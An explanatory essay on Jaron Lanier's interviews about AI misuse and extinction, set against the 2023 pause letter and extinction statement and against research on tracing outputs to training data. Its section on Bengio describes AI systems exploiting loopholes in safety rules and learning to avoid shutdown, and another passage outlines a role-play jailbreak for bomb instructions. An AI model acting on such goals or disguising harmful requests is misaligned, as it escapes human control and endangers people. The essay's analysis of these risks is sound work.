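# Jaron Lanier's 2023 and 2024 interviews on AI, human misuse and extinction

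## Lanier, his interviews and the open letters he did not sign

Jaron Lanier (born 1960) is an American computer scientist, writer and musician who helped invent virtual reality and later became one of the best-known critics of social media. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, he gave several interviews about artificial intelligence. He argued that people could use AI in ways that made them lose touch with reality and with one another, and die as a result. He did not think AI itself would rise up and destroy humanity.

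In the same months, many AI researchers and executives signed two public warnings. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023; the pause letter) asked for at least six months without training systems stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023; the extinction statement) ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Lanier signed neither, although he too thought extinction possible. He disagreed with the signatories about how it might happen and whether their way of talking about AI helped.

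### A critic inside Microsoft

Lanier started university at 13 and joined the games company Atari at 23. In the mid-1980s he and Thomas Zimmerman founded VPL Research, the first company to sell virtual reality goggles and gloves. He coined the term "virtual reality" in 1987, according to *The Lanier sphere* (2023), a long interview in the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. He has worked at Microsoft since 2006, where his work has included the Kinect motion sensor, and he reports to the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. His title, Prime Unifying Scientist, is partly a joke, because the initials of "Office of the Chief Technology Officer, Prime Unifying Scientist" spell "octopus". He also wrote *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* and appeared in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. His main complaint about the internet is that people give away their data in exchange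 for free services, which then manipulate them. He proposes what he calls data dignity, under which companies would identify the people whose data shaped a product, credit them and sometimes pay them.

Lanier's job at Microsoft gave him an obvious conflict of interest in 2023. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, which had a great deal to lose from a halt on anything stronger than GPT-4. When Calcalist asked why he had not signed, Lanier raised the conflict himself and dismissed it, saying that other Microsoft employees had signed. He was less categorical with UnHerd, a British online magazine. He said his agreement with Microsoft gives him something like academic freedom as long as he does not speak for the company, but conceded that "one is always somewhat compromised". He described the arrangement similarly in May 2026, when he told the podcast *StarTalk* that Microsoft encourages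 him to criticise it, according to the transcript by Pangambam (2026).

His answer holds up well for the extinction statement. Scott, the man he reports to, signed it, as did Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, so a wish to please his employer would have given Lanier no reason to refuse. His answer is weaker for the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute's May 2023 sample of the most prominent signatories includes three researchers from Google's DeepMind and nobody from Microsoft. Less prominent colleagues of his may well have been among the 27,565 people who had signed by then. Still, there is no sign that Microsoft's leadership wanted a halt, and Lanier's refusal suited his employer, whatever his motive.

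Better evidence that the job did not produce the opinion is the opinion's age.

### The argument before ChatGPT

Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, had already answered Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had called AI an existential threat. The piece began as an hour of uninterrupted talk, and the website Edge published it on 14 November 2014. He proposed that real AI would probably threaten people less than AI does "as a fake thing", because the idea of AI adds a layer of religion to what should be engineering.

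Lanier used recommendation engines as an example. A program tells people what to read or whom to date, and they tend to go along with it because they can't compare its suggestions with what they would have chosen without it. Their choices then become the data for the next round of recommendations. After a while nobody can tell whether the system is measuring people's tastes or creating them. Lanier expected this to cause "a rise of nonsense", a mass incompetence that he contrasted with Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. He also made an economic argument, pointing out that automatic translation depends on fresh examples from millions of human translators, whose work companies scrape every day without paying for it, and that the illusion of a machine working on its own hides those people.

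In a Guardian interview of 27 November 2022, he went further, saying of social media that extinction was "on the table as an outcome". AlterNet's *Jaron Lanier* reported the remark at the time. He argued that people survive by passing information to one another, and that they had put this process in the hands of intermediaries with an incentive to corrupt it. He did not think extinction was certain, and said that solving the climate crisis would be a sign that humanity had not become completely dysfunctional. ChatGPT came out three days after the interview, so he had already applied the claim that confusion could kill people off to Twitter before he extended it to chatbots.

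### The interviews, January 2023 to March 2024

Most of the dates below come from the list of writings and appearances that Lanier keeps on his own website.

- 22 January 2023. In *OY, A.I*, an essay for the magazine Tablet, Lanier (2023) wrote that "there is no AI", only a new kind of mash-up, his word for a recombination of things that people made. He found the charities that try to stop AI from killing everyone "unintelligible", and he feared a "reality collapse" once fakes cost less to produce than real pictures.
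- 23 March. He told the Guardian that the idea of AI surpassing people was "silly because it's made of human abilities", and that the danger lay in people becoming unable to understand one another, as Landymore reported in *VR Pioneer Warns That AI Could Drive Us All Insane*, for the website Futurism.
- 20 April. His New Yorker essay "There Is No A.I." recommended treating the technology as a form of social collaboration, since "mystery only makes mismanagement more likely", in a line that Calcalist quotes.
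- 15 May. "I'm not anti-doomist," he told UnHerd. He thought people could confuse themselves into extinction, but only if they believed too much in the intelligence of software.
- 8 June. In Calcalist he offered the Talmud as a model for AI, because its layout keeps each commentator visible on the page. A picture of a cat baking pizza on the moon might then come with the names of the 14 people whose work contributed most.
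- Mid-September. At the University of California, Berkeley, he argued for explaining a model's output by calculating which inputs had influenced it most, a record he calls provenance; UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) summarises the talk. His site dates it to 15 September, while Brown, in *Jaron Lanier, “the Father of VR”, addresses tech enthusiasts at UC Berkeley*, has the 13th.
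- 15 November. Bloomberg released an interview with him about AI's future in its series *AI IRL*.
- 10 February and 1 March 2024. He discussed how to think intelligently about AI with the physicist Brian Greene at the World Science Festival, and then published a second New Yorker essay on the subject, "How to Picture A.I."

These appearances are less independent of one another than they look in a list. Calcalist calls its June interview exclusive, but its opening quotation matches the best-known sentence of the Guardian's March interview almost word for word until the ending, where "die through insanity" becomes "drive ourselves mad". Either Lanier repeats a polished line, which would be normal for someone giving this many interviews, or Calcalist borrowed it. Either way, the June quotation doesn't add much as separate testimony, though the rest of the Calcalist interview plainly does.

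The Guardian interview appeared on 23 March, while the Future of Life Institute still had the pause letter under embargo. The letter is dated 22 March, and later accounts tend to present the interview as a reply to it. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explains that somebody shared the letter on social media too early, and that pranksters added false names before the planned release. Kahn (2023) reported on the letter for Fortune on 29 March, when it had a little over 1,100 signatories. Landymore's account of the Guardian interview does not mention any letter. UnHerd asked Lanier about his missing signature in May, and Calcalist did so in June. The contrast between him and the signatories dates from those conversations.

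### What the signatories asked for

Signatories of the pause letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If the laboratories could not agree on one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

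Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue. Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and the Institute answered that the total computation in a training run was a good proxy, so a pause could apply above some threshold. The letter also lists longer-term demands, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm, and watermarks to distinguish real material from synthetic.

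The Institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both signed, as did Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The signature count on the Institute's page eventually reached 31,810. Two other signatories did work close to Lanier's own: Tristan Harris, whom he cited to UnHerd as a fellow critic of algorithms, and Jeff Orlowski-Yang, the director of *The Social Dilemma*. The first of the letter's four rhetorical questions is whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda and untruth. Lanier shared that worry, so someone who feared mass confusion could still have signed.

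The signatories of the extinction statement ask for much less. In 22 words, they call for making the prevention of human extinction by AI "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. They do not propose a pause or any other policy. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Meyer (2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, defended the brevity by saying that longer statements obscure the main point and give people small details to object to.

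The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, names among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell signed this one as well. Musk and Wozniak did not, and neither did anyone from Meta's leadership.

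The sentence does not specify how AI might cause extinction, so someone who expected people to die out through their own confusion could have agreed with it. Hendrycks meant it more narrowly. In the press release, he separates misinformation and malicious use, which he counts as immediate risks, from the risk that future AIs "could pose a threat to human existence".

Florence Read, who interviewed Lanier for UnHerd, told him that Musk and Altman had signed the letter calling for a pause. Altman had not signed it, and he criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Of the two documents, he signed only the extinction statement, which came out two weeks after the UnHerd interview, so Lanier's answer to Read concerns the pause letter alone. The evidence on Lanier and the extinction statement is Calcalist's report in June that he had signed none of the letters, and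 probably the Berkeley talk. When an audience member there asked whether AI development should stop, Lanier mentioned a statement that a friend of his had written and "lots of people at Microsoft signed". He objected that it made AI seem like an entity. Brown's notes do not identify the statement, but the mention of Microsoft fits the extinction statement.

By Lanier's account, Altman liked "There Is No A.I." and borrowed some of its terms for his Senate testimony that May, and Scott was recommending the essay at the start of his lectures. Both men still signed the extinction statement.

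### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Lanier's central view has not changed since. In April 2025 he told the podcast The Creative Process that when a person can no longer tell a computer from a human, the human may have become more like a computer, a point he had made to UnHerd two years earlier. He lectured at Brown University on 23 April 2026. The university's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026) quotes him contrasting a "super alien angel who's going to come and save us or kill us" with what he thinks AI is, a very large form of human cooperation. He described language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as "essentially doing statistics on word order and distance". In the Tablet essay of January 2023 he had used the phrase "massive statistical tables".

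Lanier's emphasis has shifted somewhat. At Brown he called the core technology useful and criticized the culture, economics and politics around it. He also discussed how AI might contribute to new scientific theories, provided that scientists keep crediting the people whose work it draws on. The Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier on The AI future where humans get paid*, which introduces his *Existential Hope* podcast interview of 13 May 2026, describes him as arguing for optimism and for a "creativity economy", in which people earn money by contributing to AI, rather than a universal basic income.

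In the same interview, Lanier offers a practical approach to AI safety, something hard to find in his 2023 remarks. He models it on multi-factor authentication, which requires two or more separate proofs of identity before letting anyone in. Three years earlier he had told Calcalist that nobody really knows what the word "safety" means.

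## Lanier's case that people could destroy themselves through confusion

Lanier makes his argument in pieces, usually in answer to an interviewer. Put in order, it has four steps:

1. Recommendation algorithms have already made people a little more vain, paranoid and irritable.
2. Programs like ChatGPT make manipulation and fake news cheaper, faster and larger in scale.
3. People who take the software for a mind lower their own standards and judge worse.
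4. A society whose members no longer understand one another can't act in its own interest, and may not survive.

Lanier told Calcalist that advertisers pay Google and Meta for influence, but that the companies' ranking algorithms often do more harm than the advertisements because they move people into groups where their psychological and social troubles get worse. In his account, states such as Russia then add large numbers of fake users. The resulting change in each person is small, but he told UnHerd that it was enough to alter politics and mental health. He called the algorithms responsible "really dumbass-simple". He offers no measurements to support these claims.

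Lanier's most detailed scenario comes from "There Is No A.I.", as the broadcasting trade site NAB Amplify reports it. In it, a hostile government sends people convincing videos, made from social media material, of their own relatives being tortured or abducted. He also told UnHerd that he could imagine China using TikTok data on the morning of an invasion of Taiwan.

Lanier asserts the last step, from confusion to extinction, without arguing for it. In the Guardian interview, he went from mutual unintelligibility to death in one sentence. Speaking with Brian Greene in 2024, he asked whether humans could use AI to cause a calamity that threatened the species, and said "the clear answer is yes", according to NAB Amplify. He said the same was true of other technologies, and compared the situation to the climate, which people now have to take charge of because they became able to change it. The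 comparison is a good argument for responsibility, but it doesn't explain how confusion would kill everyone, when even a mass panic over abduction videos would leave most people alive.

To cause extinction, confusion would probably have to combine with something that can kill on that scale, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that people could no longer cooperate to stop. Lanier's 2022 remark about the climate crisis suggests this, and at Brown University he said that without the chain of citations that scientists keep, "we can't have core reality". But he has not developed the idea, and what he supports best is the claim that confusion makes every other danger harder to handle, which is much weaker than the claim that people could go extinct through insanity.

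### The Turing test and the Boeing 737 Max

Lanier bases the third step on his reading of the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer. If the judge can't tell which is which, the computer passes. Lanier told UnHerd that a computer might pass because it has become more like a person or because the judge has become stupid. He argued that people who enjoy treating a chatbot's output as the work of an alien intelligence can't tell whether they are lowering their own standards to make the machine seem smart. In his March 2024 essay, quoted by NAB Amplify, he added that talking about AI as a creature fails to "nurture our intuitions about its weaknesses".

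Lanier's argument is logically sound, but it proves less than he wants. He told UnHerd that human stupidity and machine intelligence are "indistinguishable logically", which is true of a single conversation with a single judge. But a researcher could show the same judges an older, weaker chatbot, and if they still recognized it as a machine, their standards would not have collapsed. Some tasks don't need a judge's impression, since anyone can test whether a computer program runs. The argument works better as a warning about everyday use, where nobody runs such checks.

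Lanier concedes that nobody can prove another person is conscious, and he calls his preference for people over machines a matter of faith with practical consequences. He thinks people are more likely to come to harm if others stop believing in them or start believing that machines are their equals.

He also relies too heavily on this step. In *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, an essay for USC Annenberg, the University of Southern California's communication school, he writes that deepfakes could do great harm to society, "but only if we insist on mystifying AI". The "only" is hard to defend. A mother who receives a faked video of her daughter's abduction panics because the video looks real, whatever she believes about AI. By Lanier's own account, social media feeds did damage too, and few of their users can have thought of a feed as a mind. Mystification might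 lead to worse laws and products, but deepfakes are dangerous even without it.

Lanier uses the Boeing 737 Max to explain what he would blame for AI disasters. He told UnHerd that the aircraft's flight correction module was the source of two crashes that killed hundreds of people, but that the module itself was probably useful. He blames the way Boeing sold it, withheld information from customers who paid less, trained pilots and wrote the documentation. He thinks a company makes a similar disaster more likely when it tells people that a chatbot is an intelligent companion they can trust, or date. He likewise says that musicians were harmed by Spotify's business model, which promoted the platform over the musician, rather than by the sending of music over the internet.

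Lanier's Boeing example blurs his distinction between the core technology and its surroundings. He says Boeing should, among other things, have given every pilot the ability to control the module, not only those whose employers had paid more. But whether a pilot can override a machine is surely a fact about the machine. On that reading, the comparison also supports the signatories of the pause letter, who wanted developers to show that a system was safe before building a stronger one.

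### What he denies, and what he hopes for

In his UnHerd interview, Lanier said he was not "anti-doomist" and warned that "we could confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code". Four months later, in September 2023, Al Jazeera ran its interview with him under a headline saying that AI "is not a threat to humans", and wrongly summed up his view as "Humanity has nothing to fear". The programme presented him as the opposite of Jaan Tallinn, who had argued on it that AI could end humanity.

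Lanier does reject the idea of AI as a rival being. Programs that outdo people at some task don't impress him. In the interview that Landymore reported, he said that a car goes faster than a runner, but nobody calls it a better runner. He told UnHerd that the *Matrix* and *Terminator* outcomes become "vanishingly unlikely" on the condition that people treat AI as a human project. He also said that nothing terrible had happened in the first year and a half because of the guardrails built by Microsoft, OpenAI and others, which suggests that he doesn't consider the technology harmless.

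Lanier also has some hopes for chatbots. He told the Guardian that a feed pushes everyone through a funnel that somebody else controls, whereas a chatbot gives a different answer each time and so gives the user back some choice and discernment. With UnHerd, he imagined two friends who disagree asking a program to combine their essays in 12 different ways. The program would only recombine words, but the friends might notice common ground, much as a therapist's suggestion to use different words can change how a patient thinks. Both hopes depend on how people behave, since someone who asks once and believes the first answer has no more choice than someone reading a feed.

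### Data dignity

Lanier's remedy is to keep track of the people behind each output. His favourite example is a Microsoft chatbot that declared its love for a New York Times journalist. People who think of the chatbot as a creature have to wonder what it wants. A record of its sources, he told Calcalist, would end the mystery by showing that the program had combined fan fiction, soap opera and other scraps. Lanier had no trace of the reply, so these sources are his guess. A list of sources would also not explain why the love story came out in that conversation and not in others.

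Lanier gave a fuller account of "data dignity", a term he credits to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, when he spoke to the neuroscientist David Eagleman on the podcast episode *Will AI kill our creativity or enhance it?* (2025). In his example, a user asks for a Christmas card and gets one, along with the twelve sources that mattered most, and can ask the program to replace one of them. Eagleman objected that a poet is only a vessel for the culture that shaped him, so naming him as the source is arbitrary. Lanier largely accepted this, but answered that technology has to serve somebody, so engineers must treat people as sources "on faith".

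Lanier wants every picture to carry a history showing who asked for it and what went into it, partly to expose fakes. He told Calcalist that nobody could be tricked by a fake if such histories existed. His own abduction scenario suggests otherwise, since he expects chaos there "even if it soon became clear that the videos were faked". Microsoft's research programme Project Provenance studies how people understand signals about where content came from, a question Microsoft describes as "underexplored". When Calcalist asked how anyone could build such a history for the whole internet, Lanier pointed to cryptocurrencies. But a fake video can deceive people without being recorded anywhere, whereas a coin missing from its ledger is worthless.

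In the USC Annenberg essay, Lanier writes that the record would also let developers "turn off the influence" of malicious or incompetent sources. In June 2024, Longpre, Mahari and Obeng-Marnu (2024) wrote that developers had no reliable way to retract data from a trained model. Lanier has since put more weight on a related use, the safety check modelled on multi-factor authentication. Suppose somebody wants bomb-making instructions and asks for a cake recipe in the voice of a film character who makes bombs. A filter that checks only the request and the answer might miss the real purpose. Lanier told The Creative Process that clever wording can't hide a bomb manual if it appears among the main sources.

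Lanier admits that most contributors would earn less than a few nickels. He told Eagleman that if someone asks for a cat playing the banjo, a million people might be interchangeable as the top source, so the system would need to measure how replaceable a source is as well as how influential. He expects significant earnings to come from work that doesn't exist yet, such as supplying data for machines that adapt human bodies to fly in open space. In the New Yorker essay, he proposed starting with the most influential contributors and letting unions and guilds bring in others over time.

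### Tracing an output to its training data

All of this assumes that somebody can work out which data shaped an output. Researchers call this problem training data attribution, and they usually define it by asking how the output would have changed if a given document had been missing from the training data. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without each document in turn, which nobody can afford to do with a large model.

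Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Each document pushes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in some direction during training. The method compares that direction with the one that would make the output more likely:

influence ≈ g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Each g is a gradient, the list of numbers that gives one of these directions. H, the Hessian, corrects for how sharply the model's error curves as the parameters change, and it has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate.

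The approximations are getting better. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a compression method that makes influence functions reusable on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million training examples. Those examples come from fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training in which developers teach a model how to respond. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) builds on the same method to find documents that make a model less safe, which is close to what Lanier wants. A developer could use its scores to leave them out of the next training run.

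Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used a method that needs less computation. They worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models' training data. Their program looks for long, unusual phrases in an answer that also appear word for word in that data. It searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds, using 40 terabytes of fast disks. In a demonstration that illustrates Lanier's point well, an Ai2 model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the program found the story's phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

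However, Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as a cause of the output, or even as a citation for it. Word-for-word matching also works poorly when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens (words or parts of words), OLMoTrace ranked the true source first 30 to 45 percentage points less often than a rival method.

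Lanier helped test his proposal in *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026). The researchers used AI models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, then trained nine small language models on them. Because the facts were invented, the researchers knew which article each answer should come from. They also added decoys, which were near-copies of an article without the crucial facts. Their best method put a correct source in its top ten results 52.2% of the time on average, against 37.3% for the best ordinary text search. It succeeded 77.2% of the time with plainly worded questions, 62.5% with questions framed as role-play, and 17.7% with indirect questions.

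The last figure is a problem for the safety check, which is meant to catch people who disguise their requests. Lanier's film character is closer to the role-play condition, but even there the method missed more than a third of the time. It also searched a collection almost a million times smaller than the one OLMoTrace covers. Li and colleagues present the method as an aid for human auditors and say a high rank doesn't prove that a document caused an answer.

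*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a newer benchmark, also uses invented facts, so the model could only have learned each fact from the documents that state it. Most real facts and styles appear in many places, so there may be no right answer about which sources a model learned them from. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT tested this with image generators. They built each generator from many parts trained on different slices of the data, so they could switch off every part trained on a given picture. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (2026), they measure the largest change that leaving out any one picture, or any one artist, can make to a generated image. That change shrank as they used more training data, up to more than 160,000 pictures, according to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable,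 study finds* (2026) gives the example of removing all of Picasso's work from the training data and still getting something like a Picasso.

Nobody yet knows whether large language models behave the same way. If they do, for many outputs there will be no 14 people to name, and Lanier's million interchangeable cats will be the normal case. Switching off one malicious source wouldn't achieve much if the model had learned the same thing from others. The finding weakens the case for individual credit more than the case for payments through guilds, because artists as a group would still have made the generator possible. Who received individual payments would also depend heavily on which tracing method the company chose. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) compares methods for tracing images and reports that almost no two shared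 more than 35% of their top-ranked sources.

An easier kind of provenance already exists. Many products fetch documents and tell the model to answer from them, so they can list their sources. Loukides and O'Reilly (2023) thought this came much closer to Lanier's vision, but it credits only the fetched documents, not the people whose work was used to train the model. ITdaily's *Microsoft Aims to Acknowledge Relevant AI Training Data in Responses* reported in March 2025 that Microsoft was looking for researchers to help make the influence of training data visible. By June 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, Microsoft was marketing its new models on the lineage of their training data as a whole. That may reassure customers' lawyers, but it doesn't show whose work shaped a particular answer.

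### Users who leave the record out

The people Lanier fears most have no reason to keep a record. OLMoTrace works only for someone who holds all of a model's training data, and many developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without releasing that data. A propagandist who runs one on private computers can leave the tracing out. In 2023 Lanier took some comfort from the cost of large models, telling UnHerd that Russia didn't quite have the resources for them. That may have been true of training one from scratch, but adapting an existing one is far cheaper. Li and colleagues, for example, adapted nine open-weight models for the *DataDignity* experiment by training them on thousands of made-up articles.

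Lanier's best reply is to reverse the burden of proof. "Any collection of bits needs a history", he writes in the New Yorker essay, and if genuine material routinely came with one, people could distrust whatever arrived without it. This would require cooperation from almost everyone except the forger. People would also have to look for the history before they reacted, which the families in his abduction scenario probably wouldn't do.

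## The case for a pause, and whether AI is an agent or a tool

In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio explained why he had signed the pause letter, and he sounded much like Lanier. He worried that people would use programs that can pass for human to manipulate public opinion, and that companies competing with ChatGPT would become less careful. He wrote that the letter did not claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous, a claim that "would be technically wrong". He thought the likely danger came from people who meant harm or didn't understand what they were doing. The letter's first question was about propaganda, so he and Lanier had little to disagree about on misuse.

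They disagree about loss of control, meaning harm from an AI system pursuing goals its makers and users did not want. Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, Bengio had expected AI that outperforms people across a vast array of tasks to be 20 to 100 years away. A few months after signing, he put it at 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*.

### How a system could end up with the wrong goal

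Bengio sees no evidence that machines cannot match human brains, which are themselves biological machines. Computers also have some advantages. Many copies of a program can learn at once and pool trillions of parameters, while people pass on what they know through language at a few bits per second. A system that was good only with language could still be dangerous, because it could persuade or pay people to act for it.

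The summary of his argument in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* contrasts AI with tools such as toasters and calculators, which people use for their own goals. Developers often give an AI system a goal and leave it to work out the steps. Bengio explains in his 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, how this can go wrong even if nobody wants it to. Engineers design how the system learns rather than designing its behaviour directly, and what it learns is hard to inspect.

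Suppose an AI system has a main goal and a safety rule written in ordinary language. If it can easily achieve the goal while respecting every reading of the rule, nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it will probably find a reading that fits the rule's wording but not its purpose, as a company's lawyers sometimes do with a law. A more capable system searches better, so it should be harder to constrain.

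Some steps are useful for almost any goal. A system can't finish its task once somebody switches it off, so it may learn to avoid shutdown even though nobody asked it to. In Bengio's view, understanding people doesn't solve the problem, because a system could know exactly what they want and still not do it.

In the FAQ he splits the risk into four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
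- B: given A, somebody will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, somebody will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: existing defences will prevent a catastrophe anyway.

risk ≈ P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

The middle bracket is the chance of misuse (B) or loss of control (C), treating them as independent. Separating the two shows how much the result depends on Lanier's doubts. With made-up values of 50% for A, 20% each for B and C, and 90% for D, the risk is 1.8%. Someone who considers loss of control impossible sets C to zero and gets 1%, which is still high for a catastrophe. Lanier might also want a lower value for D, since a confused society defends itself badly. Nobody has good data for any of these inputs, and Bengio offers the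 formula as a poll for experts to fill in.

The argument is weakest in the step from a system that exploits a badly written rule to one that kills everybody. Bengio says that, given the stakes, people who see no danger should have to supply very strong evidence, but he doesn't say that this will happen. It is fair to ask a company about to train such a system for that evidence, but the demand isn't much of a reason to expect catastrophe.

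### The race between laboratories

According to Jaan Tallinn, competition keeps AI laboratories from checking each system before building the next. Chace, in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, reports that he calls the contest between them a "suicide race", which they may have entered reluctantly. Al Jazeera interviewed Tallinn in August 2023, about two weeks before it interviewed Lanier. The notice of the programme in Semafor's *Does artificial intelligence pose a risk to humans?* (2023) describes his worry that machines might soon not need human input.

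According to the same account, staff at the Future of Life Institute considered asking for an indefinite pause before the institute chose six months. One argument for the shorter pause was that if the laboratories couldn't agree even to that, they would show that they were caught in a competition nobody controlled. Another was that six months would not give China time to overtake the United States. The laboratories did not agree to a pause, which fits Tallinn's diagnosis, though some may simply have thought it a bad idea.

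Tallinn also worries about misuse. According to the Inquirer's *AI arms race coming, fears Skype engineer* (2023), he told Al Jazeera that anyone with enough money might build AI robots "without attribution", and people would then have to fear "swarms of slaughterbots" when they went outdoors. Lanier could have made the same complaint about attribution, since he wants every output to carry a record of who asked for it.

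### Why Lanier would not sign

Lanier told UnHerd that the letter "fundamentally still mystified the technology" by treating it as an alien entity. He argued that nobody can tell what regulation would help with an alien, or what would count as harm. He made a similar argument to Calcalist, adding that people think they know what "safety" and "fairness" mean but don't, so they can't turn them into code. He compared the difficulty of listing everything malicious people might do to the fairy tale about a genie who grants three wishes, because any wording can be misread. Keeping track of contributors, by contrast, gives engineers a definite task.

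Lanier has a point about the wording of the Future of Life Institute's letter, which refers to "powerful digital minds" and asks whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace them. "Alien" is his word, but it is a reasonable paraphrase.

However, the signatories' demands don't depend on AI having a mind. The Future of Life Institute told critics who regarded human-level AI as hype that systems were growing more powerful whatever anyone called them. In 2022, for instance, researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could be used to design new biochemical weapons. The Institute's precedent for a pause, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, also concerned something without intentions. Scientists who had halted their experiments worked out rules there for resuming them.

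Bengio also considers consciousness irrelevant. He cares what a system can do and what goal it pursues, and he counts a program as having a goal if its training gave it one. A chess program, for example, has the goal of winning in this limited sense and is able to achieve it.

Lanier's objection about definitions would also apply to aircraft and drugs, yet regulators test and license both without a complete definition of "safe". He told Calcalist it was good news that AI companies were approaching regulators and asking for rules, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the key words are too vague to use.

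Lanier's genie comparison is also close to Bengio's argument about G and S. Lanier concluded that engineers should stop trying to define safety and concentrate on people. Bengio faced nearly the same difficulty and concluded that nobody should build a much more powerful AI before knowing how to specify what it should do. Bengio's conclusion seems more natural.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

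Other critics also disliked the language but did not share Lanier's fear of extinction. The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, replied to the letter on 31 March. They agreed with its call for provenance and watermarking but objected to almost everything else. They argued that talk of digital minds makes people trust chatbots uncritically and "misattributes agency" (quoted in Axbom, 2023) when the builders are accountable.

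That part is consistent with Lanier's views. But Gebru and colleagues treat an AI apocalypse as a fantasy that draws attention away from companies that exploit workers, take data and concentrate power. They want laws that force those companies to disclose their training data and make them liable for what their products do. They also accused the signatories of addressing none of the harms already under way, including the spread of synthetic media. This was unfair, since the letter raises the problem of propaganda and proposes watermarks, which Gebru and colleagues had just endorsed.

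Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, answered that citing researchers only means claiming that they endorse the sentence in question, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom the letter also cites, agreed with parts of it but disliked how it used her work. She had argued in a co-written paper that AI already in wide use could influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and so add to existential risk without reaching human-level intelligence. The paper describes roughly the step Lanier leaves out when he argues that confusion could lead to extinction.

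Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, has since argued that the term "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies. She writes that systems that predict protein shapes, play Go or produce text are separate and purpose-built, and that putting them under one name creates the illusion of something that learns flexibly. This describes most of the field's history well, but it fits current language models badly because the same model can write verse, software and mathematics.

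### Cars, runners and the Riemann hypothesis

Lanier had called the idea of AI surpassing people "silly". On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

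If Lanier meant that a program made from human work can't do what no human has managed, the proof shows he was wrong. He could fairly reply that the proof rests on generations of human mathematics and that a human guided the program. Both are true, but the idea of a program surpassing people still isn't silly, because a whole can often do what none of its parts can.

The Riemann proof doesn't refute Lanier's comparison between a car and a runner, and no other result could, because the comparison only settles which activities share a name. Anyone who classes the proof as driving rather than running can class the next result the same way.

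For the same reason, the comparison with cars can't show that a more capable system is safe. Cars aren't better runners, yet crashes kill more than a million people a year, and governments license drivers and set speed limits. The comparison also assumes that a person controls the AI, which the signatories doubt.

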